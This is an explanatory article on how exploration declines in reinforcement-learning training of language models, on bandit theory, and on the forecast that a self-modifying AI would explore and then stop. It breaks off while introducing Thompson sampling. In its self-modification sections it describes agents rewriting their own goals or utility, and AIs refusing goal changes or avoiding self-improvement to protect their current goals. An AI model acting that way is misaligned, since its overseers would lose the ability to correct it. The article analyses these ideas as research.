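# Measuring how quickly exploration declines in trained AI systems, and what the measurements imply for forecasts

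## Exploration, exploitation and how AI systems are trained

Many AI systems learn by trial and error. The system produces an action or an answer, a scoring procedure rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rated behaviour more likely. This learning depends on exploration, which means choosing actions or answers partly to learn from the results, or producing varied attempts so that a better one can emerge. Exploitation means repeating what already looks best. Exploration usually declines during training.

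Researchers have measured the decline in exploration in several ways, and their measurements do not always agree. The results bear on a forecast that a more advanced AI system, able to modify itself, would explore for a time and then keep repeating the best thing it had found. The two questions are how fast exploration declines in current systems and whether that speed is evidence about later systems that can modify themselves.

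### The gambler's problem

The standard model of the tradeoff is a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each machine pays out with a fixed probability, which the gambler does not know and can learn about only by playing. Suppose the gambler has played two machines five times each, and the left one has paid three times and the right one once. Playing only the left machine from now on is exploitation. But five plays are weak evidence. A machine that truly pays 60% of the time will pay at most once in five plays about 9% of the time, so the right machine may also have the 60% payout rate that the left one has shown so far.

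Whether to spend more on the right-hand machine depends on how many coins remain. Anything the gambler learns from the last coin comes too late to use. But with a thousand coins left, putting twenty more into the right-hand machine might lose the gambler eight wins if that machine is as poor as it seems. If it turns out to pay ten percentage points more often than the left, playing it with the remaining 980 coins will bring in about 98 extra wins. A sensible gambler therefore explores early and exploits late, so some decline in exploration is good play. But a gambler who gives up on a machine too soon, after an unlucky start, never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

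### One round of training on a maths problem

A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. The gambler's policy might be "left 90%, right 10%". In a language model, the policy is a neural network, and each action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. The network's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, so researchers can compare an early checkpoint with a late one. The reward is the score the training procedure gives an outcome.

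Sampling temperature changes the model's choices without changing its weights. Before each token is drawn, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, while higher ones give unlikely tokens a better chance but risk producing nonsensical tokens and hallucinations, according to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026).

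Much of the recent research on declining exploration concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). This method takes a base model, already trained on a large body of text, and trains it further on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the settings of one such run, which produced the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One of the problems reproduced in the paper is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1.

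Under those settings the model writes 16 separate attempts at a problem, at temperature 1. A program rewards each attempt whose final answer matches the known one, with a further reward for following the required format. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

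If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, leaving aside the reward for format. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update changes the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. GRPO also restrains how far a single update can move a token's probability, and it applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy. Each update in DeepSeek's run combined 32 problems, or 512 attempts, and the run lasted 10,400 updates. With one attempt per problem, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

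This kind of update works only when the attempts in a group earn different rewards. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the problem in that round. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the engineer Verma (2026) writes that as exploration declines and the attempts at a problem become more alike, their rewards do too, and learning stalls.

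### Entropy

The usual measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability is entropy. If the possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where Σ means adding up over all the actions and ln is the natural logarithm. Take a model that gives three possible next words the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The three terms come to about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80. A model that always picked the same word would have an entropy of zero. One that gave all three words an equal chance would have ln 3, or about 1.10, the most that three options allow.

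Temperature shifts the figure even though the weights stay the same:

| Temperature | Word A | Word B | Word C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

A language model chooses one token at a time, so a single response yields hundreds or thousands of entropy values. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, define policy entropy as the average of these values over the tokens of each response and then over many responses. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in that average towards zero during training. In their GRPO runs, it began with a sharp drop in the first 50 steps.

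### Why rewarding success narrows the next round

Some puzzles have several correct answers, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Suppose the model produces one valid colouring 20% of the time and another 5% of the time. In rounds of 16 attempts, the more common one will appear about three times per round on average, and the rarer one will be missing from 44% of rounds. The checker rewards both equally, but the update can only reinforce answers that appeared. When the rarer colouring is missing, the more common one gains probability partly at its expense, because the probabilities must add up to one, and the gap between them is wider at the start of the next round.

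In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) found that each GRPO update is expected to increase the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two equally correct answers, by an amount proportional to the difference between those probabilities. The more probable answer therefore gains faster as its lead grows. An answer whose probability falls well below one divided by the number of attempts hardly ever appears again, and it cannot recover unless it appears. If its probability is 1%, for instance, 16 attempts will all miss it 85% of the time.

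They tested the mechanism in a small artificial environment with three correct outputs, where they could observe the whole policy at every step. Probability became concentrated on the correct output that had been most likely at the start. When all the outputs started equally likely, chance differences in sampling put one ahead, and training amplified its lead. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, saw the same pattern in a real language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with public weights, and tracked its answers to a colouring problem with six valid solutions. The model became more accurate, and one solution came to dominate its correct answers.

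The narrowing comes from the policy learning from its own samples, and the reward itself doesn't require it. Lochab and colleagues point out that a policy that spreads its attempts evenly over all the correct answers scores the same as one that always repeats a single correct answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and calls collapse unavoidable for an idealised policy trained to maximise its average reward.

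That conclusion depends on the set-up. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, studied training with a penalty for departing from the base model. If the checker has already scored every correct solution, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had before. The common solution's lead then grows in absolute terms, but a ratio of four to one stays four to one. In this model, the ratio changes only if sampling is incomplete, so that likely solutions earn a reward and unlikely ones are missed. Lochab and colleagues had set the penalty to zero, which removes an influence that would otherwise keep the ratio steady.

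Cui and colleagues, summarising their own research in *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training software verl, report that rewarding a likely action lowers entropy while rewarding a rare one raises it. Over a whole run, the effect of rewarding likely actions is larger, so entropy falls. Part of that fall comes from learning, because a model that stops giving wrong answers has fewer answers to choose from. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considers some reduction desirable for this reason. But Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, describe the model's probability continuing to concentrate on fewer of the correct solutions long after the total chance of a correct answer has levelled off.

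### Three meanings of exploration

Researchers use "exploration" to mean randomness in single choices, variety among whole solutions, or deliberate information-seeking. A system can have a lot of one and very little of another.

Token entropy measures the randomness of single choices, and it takes little compute because the model already supplies the probabilities. But it doesn't measure what a choice leads to. A model might phrase the same proof in a thousand ways, which gives high entropy even though every version contains the same idea. Entropy can also be very low in a model that uses more than one method. Suppose every token in a 500-token solution is certain except one, where the model picks between algebra and geometry with equal probability. Entropy at that token is 0.69 nats, but the average over the response is 0.0014, which looks like a total collapse even though the model uses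 both methods equally often.

Variety among whole solutions is therefore a separate quantity, and measuring it requires a way to decide when two answers are really different. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) points out that token-level methods cannot tell whether two differently worded attempts follow the same strategy, so it uses a second language model to group the attempts by strategy. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid needing such a judge by choosing tasks where a program can check an answer and identify which solution it is.

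Calculating entropy over complete responses, instead of token by token, does not solve the problem either. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that invalid responses to a reasoning task vastly outnumber valid ones, so high entropy may only reflect variety among wrong answers. The useful quantity is variety among the correct answers.

When the gambler plays the right-hand machine because she knows little about it, she is deliberately seeking information. This doesn't require randomness. She could add a bonus to each machine's average payout, larger for machines with fewer plays, and always choose the machine with the highest total. That policy explores systematically, but it has zero entropy at every step because the record of past plays fully determines the next one. If she instead tossed a coin to choose each play, her policy would have the maximum entropy for two machines, but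 she would never use what she learned.

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in the common algorithms for training language models comes mainly from random sampling of tokens, which engineers adjust through temperature and bonuses for higher entropy. The survey also notes that the probability of finding a correct solution this way falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. If each of 50 steps has a 95% chance of being correct, the whole chain succeeds about 8% of the time.

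### Decline during training and decline during use

When exploration declines during training, the weights have changed, so a later checkpoint explores less on every new problem, for every user. Exploration can also decline while the weights stay fixed, because the model responds to what it has already seen. Suppose a fully trained language model plays the slot machines by text, with a running record of the payouts in its prompt. It may try every machine at first and settle on one by the fiftieth play. Settling may have been the right decision, and the model can still explore as it did at first if the record is erased and the game restarts.

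A similar decline can happen within a single answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* proposes the hypothesis that a model's uncertainty about the next token tends to fall as the text before it grows. In an experiment on a multiple-choice knowledge test, branching an answer into several versions near its start gave better majority votes than branching it late.

Training can also increase or reduce how much a model searches during use. As training went on, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer responses in which it checked its work and tried alternative approaches before answering. Separate attempts at a problem could therefore become more alike even as each attempt includes more search. In a system that updates its own weights as it works, training and use are no longer separate, so a preference it forms from one short run of experience can become part of the next checkpoint.

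## The forecast that a self-modifying system will explore first and then stop

A self-modifying system is an AI system that changes its own weights, code or learning settings, or chooses the data that change them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued that such a system, once far more capable than people, would explore for a limited time and then stop.

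The forecast comes from reasoning about goals and trade-offs, not from measurements of existing systems. It predicts that the system will stop exploring because it concludes that more exploration would not be worthwhile, whereas a language model's outputs narrow during training because the model rarely samples its less likely correct answers.

### Paperclips and cheesecake

An early version of the idea appears in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), an essay by Yudkowsky about the human dislike of repetition. Yudkowsky argues that boredom is only one way to make a creature explore. He is replying to people who reason that every rational agent will sometimes get bored and try something new, because it must balance exploration against exploitation. He says boredom may have evolved in people because exploring was useful, but people now want novelty for its own sake, and other minds need not share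 that desire.

Yudkowsky's contrasting case is a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. It would put some resources into searching for better ways to make paperclips or to harvest material from stars, and the rest into harvesting and manufacturing. It would always repeat the best method it had found so far. The search would take a large share of its resources early on, because an early improvement benefits all later production, and the share would shrink as the improvements got smaller. Much of this search might involve no trial and error, since he thinks abstract reasoning can be more efficient.

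Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online resource for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This time the AI wants to eat tasty cheesecake, has a billion galaxies to use, and cannot calculate the best recipe in advance. It might spend its first million years, and one galaxy, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating any, until the expected gain from another recipe was infinitesimal. Then it would switch "all at once" to turning the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found, and eat only that kind until the end of time.

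One galaxy is a billionth of the supply, so using it for experiments sacrifices at most about a billionth of the total cheesecake. The experiments are worthwhile if they lead to a discovery that makes the rest of the cheesecake tastier by more than a billionth. A second galaxy of experiments would have to produce a further improvement of about the same size, but by then the AI has already tried every plausible recipe, so it stops exploring.

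The two examples imply different curves. In the paperclip case, exploration tapers off, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it ever reaches zero. In the cheesecake case, it stays high and then drops to zero in one step, so measurements taken shortly before the drop might show no decline.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the cheesecake story a simplified example and expect the preferences of real AIs to be "wildly complex". They say the sudden switch is the best strategy when the AI values cheesecakes by number and tastiness, a recipe stays just as tasty once the AI has learned it, and there is no penalty for repetition.

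### Curiosity as a drive and as a calculation

Soares had made a related argument in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. People use "curiosity" for a pleasure they value in itself, for the drive that animals evolved, and for the investigating behaviour it produces. He thinks a capable AI will need the behaviour, because it has to notice surprises and look into them until it understands them. But he argues that this gives no reason to expect it to feel the pleasure, though he explicitly doesn't rule out something "vaguely like a human drive".

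The behaviour could instead come from calculating the value of information, which is how much better the system expects a decision to turn out if it learns something first. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips an hour by its usual method. An untested method has a 10% chance of making 150 an hour and a 90% chance of making 50, and a one-hour trial would show which. The trial hour yields 60 paperclips on average, 40 fewer than usual. But the trial also gives the machine a 10% chance of making 50 extra paperclips in every later hour, which averages five an hour. The trial is therefore worth running if more than eight hours of production remain after it.

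A machine with a built-in drive to try unfamiliar methods might run the trial with only three hours left, which would lose it 25 paperclips on average. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the calculation to replace the drive because of this kind of waste. They compare adding a curiosity drive to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors. Opening the door is useful when you want to drive somewhere, but enjoying it wouldn't make you better at buying groceries.

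One difficulty is that the value of a discovery is often impossible to estimate beforehand. A person who digs up an odd patch of soil out of idle curiosity may find treasure that no calculation would have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could study past cases in which idle investigation proved useful and adopt a policy based on them, such as always investigating strange noises, and investigating discoloured soil when doing so takes little effort. They think a superintelligence would most likely work this way, though they say it isn't guaranteed. They are more confident of the narrower claim that AIs won't care about the particular human form of curiosity.

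### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Exploration is useful to the system only as a means to its other goals.
2. The returns on exploration diminish until more of it costs more than it is worth.
3. A system able to edit itself would replace any curiosity drive with a value-of-information calculation.

The conclusion is that exploration ends and does not return.

Whether exploration is only a means depends on the system's values, which researchers could in principle discover, but not by studying the world it explores. Whether exploration has diminishing returns depends on facts about the world, such as how much there is to discover and how fast things change. The claim about self-editing depends on both what the system wants and whether it can predict what an edit will do.

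Yudkowsky also judges that endless repetition would be a bad future by human values. A reader can accept the forecast and reject this judgement. One commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* saw no objection to permanent bliss, at least after people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

### Systems that value discovery for itself

An agent can have discovery as its goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, mention a "knowledge-seeking agent" whose utility is one minus the probability that its beliefs gave to what it has observed. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's goals. This agent's utility is high when it observes things it thought unlikely, so its goal is to explore.

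Training could also produce such a value by accident. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, describes an example in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). Researchers rewarded an AI only for opening locked chests, which required keys. Keys were always scarce in training, so collecting every key helped the AI earn more reward. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. It had learned to pursue keys because they used to lead to reward. A system that earned its early rewards by exploring might come to value exploration in the same way.

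Yudkowsky and Soares accept this possibility in a footnote, where they say that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about finding things out. They doubt that these would look like human curiosity, but that is not enough to support the explore-then-stop forecast, because an AI with an inhuman desire to investigate would still keep investigating.

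Curiosity may also be what makes a learner capable. A commenter on Soares's essay grants that a superintelligence could produce curious behaviour through planning, but asks, "how do you get there?" The commenter argues that a curiosity drive supplements the reward signal and lets a learner improve its abilities through free play. If this is right, the forecast could still hold for a system that is already superintelligent. But that system would probably have a curiosity drive when it first became able to edit itself, and the forecast would depend on whether it then removed the drive.

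### When learners need curiosity

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, takes the opposite view in a much longer reply under the same essay, and republished the reply as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. Gwern argues that learners acquire curiosity only if it increases their reward, which requires several conditions at once. The surroundings must be unpredictable enough that there is something to learn, but not so unpredictable that learning is useless. The learner must be able to remember what it discovers and act on it, and must live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of exploring. Gwern points out that plants are never curious, and that the young are more curious than the old.

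AI systems can share experience in ways animals cannot. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat's trained software could be copied into each new body and would need only a few seconds or minutes of adjustment. Robots could also pool records of their experiences and learn from human records, including years of video of people doing foolish things. Random actions may supply the remaining exploration. Gwern notes that the epsilon-greedy method, which takes a random action with a small probability and otherwise takes the action that looks best, works surprisingly well.

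A population of AIs could also explore even if none of its members appeared to be exploring. In posterior sampling, each agent picks a hypothesis about the world at random, with more likely hypotheses picked more often, and acts as if it were true. One robot might act on the theory that the best ore lies to the north, and another on the theory that it lies to the south. Each continues until it succeeds or is destroyed, and a central model learns from the result. Gwern describes the individual robots as closed-minded fanatics, although the group is exploring well.

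This supports the claim that an AI can do without a curiosity drive, but it weakens the case that an AI that loses the drive will stop exploring. Researchers who measured only one of these robots would record almost no exploration. They would have to compare many copies to detect the exploration.

### Whether the returns run out

Another commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* agrees that exploration is a means to other ends but disputes how soon it stops being useful. The commenter argues that the paperclip maximiser settles into repetition only because, in the example Yudkowsky chose, it has already searched everything worth searching. An efficient searcher with most of its options still unexplored avoids repeating its searches, which looks like boredom from the outside.

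Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by making their example so large. They suppose that their AI would use a galaxy's matter and energy to investigate every technology with the slightest chance of helping. That is plausible when the goal is cheesecake, but nobody knows how much there is to discover about more complicated goals. For instance, a system whose goal is to win a strategy game against improving opponents can't settle on one strategy, because the opponents will learn to beat it. The condition that a recipe's tastiness stays the same once learned rules out such cases.

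The forecast also requires a goal for which repeating the same success counts as further progress. The paperclip maximiser values a second identical paperclip as much as the first. But an AI that wanted to prove as many different theorems as possible would gain nothing from proving the same one twice. It might settle on a single method of proof, but it would have to keep applying that method to new problems. For some goals, then, the forecast could be right that the system stops looking for new methods but wrong that it keeps repeating the same result.

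### Whether a system would edit out its curiosity

Suppose a system values discovery and becomes able to rewrite itself. Everitt and colleagues worked out when an agent in this position keeps its goals. In their model each action has two parts, something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or goals it will have at the next step. The outcome depends on how the agent evaluates that choice:

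| Agent | Goals used to judge the future | Policy expected in the future | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have after the edit | Present or edited | It rewrites its goals so that every outcome gets full marks |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | Present | It is indifferent to edits and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present ones | Edited | It makes only edits that leave it acting optimally by its original goals |

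The realistic agent gives an action the value

Q = E[uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁)]

E means the expected value, uₜ is the immediate utility by the agent's present goals, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. Vₜ(πₜ₊₁) is the value, still by the present goals, of everything that follows if the edited policy πₜ₊₁ takes over. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a command for setting its own utility permanently to 1. A hedonistic program uses the command, but a realistic one leaves it alone because it predicts that its future self would stop trying to win, which counts as a loss by its present goals.

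An agent that has discovery among its goals has the same reason to keep its curiosity, since a version without it would discover less, and the present agent would count that as a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares use this reasoning themselves when they imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It would refuse to be changed into an AI that seeks happiness, even knowing it would be glad afterwards, because the change would mean fewer cubes. By the same logic, an AI that wants to make discoveries should refuse any change that would stop it wanting to.

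They nevertheless write that an AI with a curiosity drive "might well" replace it with a calculation. The two claims are compatible if the drive is only a habit that serves other goals. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion about habits. Rules such as epsilon-greedy typically lower an agent's expected utility because they make it take actions that look worse than the best available, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Whether curiosity survives depends on whether it is one of the system's goals or only a means to them.

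Most systems would have several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that what helps with one goal need not help with an agent's whole set of goals, and applies this to self-preservation. Removing curiosity would free resources for making paperclips, but if the system also values discovery, the net result depends on how much weight each goal has. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another of the book's online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI would settle such conflicts by its own idea of a flaw. They say only that it "still might" decide to drop a curiosity drive, and they make an exception for systems that prefer to gather information in an emotional way.

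The protection is weaker for an agent that makes mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose choices can each fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. If its utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, the most it can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ). After t steps of possible self-editing, its loss of future value can be as large as

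min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the most the agent can expect is 10. The possible loss starts at 0.01 and grows to the full 10 by step 67 because of discounting. A loss 66 steps ahead counts today for about a thousandth of its size, so an edit that will lose the agent the full 10 at that point can look like a loss of about 0.01 now.

Tětek and colleagues found no such growth in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discount rates. Their figures are worst cases for an agent that can edit itself in any way at any time without human correction, and they don't expect every such agent to do so badly. The result also doesn't predict which way the goals will drift, so careless edits could either remove a system's interest in discovery or give it one.

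### Whether a system would edit itself at all

Salib argues that an AI capable of improving itself would have good reason not to, because the improved version might have different goals and compete with the original. In his example, an AI is rewarded in training for making paperclips and comes to value bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting instead. The first AI would see this as a dangerous failure. It could copy its reward function into the successor, but not the goals it had learned, because those are spread across billions of parameters that it cannot interpret.

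Salib expects AIs to understand this risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to control what an improved version will want. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, "at least if the AIs have their way". He allows that people might push capabilities further without the AIs' help.

Replacing a curiosity drive is a smaller change than training a successor, but it alters the system's motives, so the same caution applies. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs able to improve themselves probably will. They and Salib both assume that a system judges an edit by its present goals, but they differ over how soon it could predict the edit's effect on those goals. Everitt and colleagues assumed that their agent knew the consequences of its edits. Salib also holds that an AI would improve itself once it learned to control the goals of its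 improved versions, so his argument implies that the removal of curiosity would be delayed but does not rule it out.

### Whether exploration could resume

Even if all three premises hold, they do not show that the system will never explore again. The machine that makes 100 paperclips an hour should skip the trial when five hours of work remain. If a customer then extends the order by a thousand hours, the trial becomes worth running by the same calculation. The machine would also explore again if its usual method began to fail. A system that stops exploring because the value of information is low can restart when that value rises, provided it keeps calculating it.

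Exploration would be harder to recover if the system had deleted its means of exploring or had stopped because of a mistaken belief. Everitt and colleagues warn that even an agent that acts optimally on its beliefs may explore too little to discover that they are wrong, like the gambler who gives up on a machine after early losses.

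## How fast exploration should decline in an ideal learner

A good learner explores less as it finds out more, so a decline in exploration is a fault only if it is too fast. The multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, provides a standard for how fast exploration should decline. The right speed depends mainly on how long the learner will keep choosing and whether the machines' payouts change over time.

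### Regret

Regret is the reward a learner can expect to lose because it did not know the best option from the start. Over n rounds it is

Rₙ = nμ* − E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ]

where μ* is the mean reward of the best option and Xₜ is the reward in round t. With two options, regret equals the gap between their means, Δ, multiplied by the expected number of plays of the inferior one. If the gap is 0.5, a hundred plays of the inferior option cost 50.

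Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner picks an option at random in 10% of rounds. Half of its random picks land on the inferior option, which adds an average of 0.025 to its regret each round, or 250 over 10,000 rounds and 25,000 over a million. Lattimore and Szepesvári show in *Bandit Algorithms*, a standard textbook, that if the exploration rate instead starts at a suitable level and falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

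### Explore, then commit

The simplest strategy is to try each option m times and then play the one with the better average for all the remaining rounds. If m is too small, the learner may commit to the wrong option, and if it is too large, the trials themselves waste reward. For two options whose rewards vary around their means with a standard deviation of 1, Lattimore and Szepesvári derive the limit

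Rₙ ≤ mΔ + nΔ exp(−mΔ²/4)

The first term is the cost of trying the inferior option m times. The second is the cost of playing it for the whole run, multiplied by an upper limit on the probability of committing to it. For large n, the sum is smallest when

m = (4/Δ²) ln(nΔ²/4)

rounded up to a whole number. With a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, 4/Δ² is 16 and the logarithm of 625 is about 6.44, so the learner should try each option 104 times.

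| Rounds in total | Trials of each option | Share of rounds spent on trials | Upper limit on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 13% | 42 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 2.1% | 60 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 0.28% | 78 |
| 1,000,000 | 177 | 0.035% | 97 |

A run a hundred times longer needs only 70% more trials. Each extra trial of both options lowers the upper bound on the probability of committing to the wrong option by about 6%, so 73 more trials offset a hundredfold increase in the loss from a mistake.

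How many times a learner should try each option depends more on the gap between the options' average rewards and the noise in those rewards than on the length of the run. With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, it should try each of the two options 1,288 times, about a quarter of the run in total. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, they vary less, and with a gap of 0.5 the number of trials per option drops from 104 to 32. The number of trials alone therefore doesn't show whether a learner stopped exploring too early.

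The formula is also cautious, because it minimises an upper limit on regret. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, regret itself over 10,000 rounds is lowest with about 70 trials of each option. Stopping after 20 would be too early. The trials would add only 10 to the learner's regret, but it would have a 6% chance of committing to the wrong option and losing nearly 5,000, which is an expected loss of almost 300.

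The formula requires the gap, which a real learner doesn't know. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, gives a version that needs only the length of the run, n, and sets m to n^(2/3). That means 464 trials of each option over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 trials of each over a million. Under this rule, the loss per round falls towards zero as runs get longer, whatever the gap, but the learner wastes many trials when the gap is large. The learner could instead alternate between the options until their averages differ by more than chance could easily explain, and then commit to the one with the better average.

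### What a permanent switch costs

Committing to one option for good increases regret even if the options never change and the learner knows how many rounds remain. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, proved that explore-then-commit strategies are always worse than the best possible strategy for two options with normally distributed rewards, whether or not the learner knows the gap between the options' average rewards. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, these strategies have at least twice the regret of the best strategy in long runs.

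The extra loss arises because both averages are uncertain after equal numbers of trials. A learner that keeps its choice open mostly tries the option that looks better, and soon knows that option's mean almost exactly. Only the other average is then uncertain, so the learner needs about half as many trials of the inferior option to be equally sure which is better. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) removes the disadvantage in long runs by adding a checkpoint at which the learner rechecks its choice before committing again.

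A single permanent switch is exactly optimal in a narrower case, where the learner knows the number of rounds and chooses between an uncertain option and one with a known payoff. The learner should play the uncertain option until the evidence against it is strong enough, then play the known one until the end. Playing the known option teaches it nothing, and the time left to benefit from a discovery keeps shrinking, so the learner never gains a reason to switch back. The cheesecake example comes close to these conditions because tastes don't change and the supply of galaxies is limited.

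### When the end is unknown

A learner that doesn't know when the run will end can plan for 1,000 rounds and, if it is still running, start over with a plan for 2,000, then 4,000, and so on. With a gap of 0.5, it would try each option 67 times under the first plan, 78 under the second and 89 under the third. Measurements would show its exploration stopping and then returning in bursts, at longer and longer intervals.

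No strategy that works well in every fixed world can stop exploring for good if the run has no end. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of n, however small, whatever the means of the options. They proved that in the long run any such strategy must try each inferior option at least about

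ln n / I

times. I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence one trial gives, on average, that the option is not as good as the best one. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, I is Δ²/2, so the minimum is 2 ln n/Δ². If the gap is 0.5, it is 8 ln n, or about 74 trials by round 10,000 and 111 by round one million.

The reason is that a good option can, by chance, produce the same results as an inferior one. Suppose a learner tries an option s times, gets poor results and gives up on it. If the option were slightly better than the favourite, it would still produce results this poor with probability roughly exp(−sI). The learner would then lose reward in nearly every later round, so its expected loss is proportional to n exp(−sI). For this loss to stay small as n grows, s must grow at least as fast as ln n / I.

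The required trials soon become very rare. When the gap is 0.5, each tenfold increase in the length of the run adds about 18 of them. That averages one trial in about 4,900 rounds between rounds 10,000 and 100,000, and one in about 490,000 between rounds one million and ten million. A researcher who observed this learner for a few thousand late rounds would probably see no exploration and might wrongly conclude that it had stopped.

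An exponential decline is too fast by this standard. If the exploration rate starts at 10% and halves every 1,000 rounds, the learner makes only about 144 exploratory choices in total, even if it runs forever. A rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the round number, halves between rounds 1,000 and 2,000 but does not halve again until round 4,000, and the total number of exploratory choices grows without limit. A constant half-life of exploration is therefore a warning sign in an open-ended run, though it may be harmless in a short one.

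The bound has two limitations as a benchmark. It describes what happens as n grows without end, and Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that a strategy could meet its conditions and still play a single option for the first 10¹⁰⁰ rounds. It also assumes that a learner learns nothing about the other options by trying one. In one of their examples, two machines pay out with probabilities that always add up to one, so a learner can learn about both by playing either. A system that generalises well from one action to another may need much less exploration than the bound implies.

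### Upper-confidence-bound rules

Calculating the exact best strategy is usually impractical. With five win-or-lose machines and only 50 rounds, a computer would have to consider about 100 billion states. Researchers who test language models on bandit problems therefore compare them with simpler rules that come close to the Lai–Robbins minimum.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule scores each option by the highest mean it could plausibly have. In one version, the learner plays every option once and then, in each round t, calculates for each option

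average reward + √(2 ln f(t) / number of plays)

where f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)². It plays the option with the highest score and updates that option's average and number of plays. The second term is an exploration bonus, which shrinks each time the learner plays the option and grows slowly while it doesn't.

Suppose that by round 1,000 the learner has played option A 940 times, with an average of 1.0, and option B 59 times, with an average of 0.5. A's bonus is 0.15 and B's is 0.60, giving scores of 1.15 and 1.10, so the learner plays A. If the averages stay the same and it keeps playing A, B's score overtakes A's at around round 1,600. The learner then tries B again, which lowers B's bonus, and returns to A.

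Lai and Robbins introduced the first rule of this type. An earlier scheme by Robbins forced the learner to try each option at rounds fixed in advance and spaced increasingly far apart. UCB rules instead use the results so far to decide when to try an option again. The version above reaches the Lai–Robbins minimum in long runs when rewards are normally distributed.

Lattimore and Szepesvári compared a simpler UCB rule with explore-then-commit in simulations of 1,000 rounds with two options. Explore-then-commit did slightly better when they used the gap between the options to choose the best number of trials. With a fixed number of trials, it usually did no better than UCB. They report that a refined UCB rule, which doesn't use the gap, beat even the version of explore-then-commit that does.

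### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933 with medical trials in mind, explores through randomness. It is posterior sampling carried out by one learner over many rounds:

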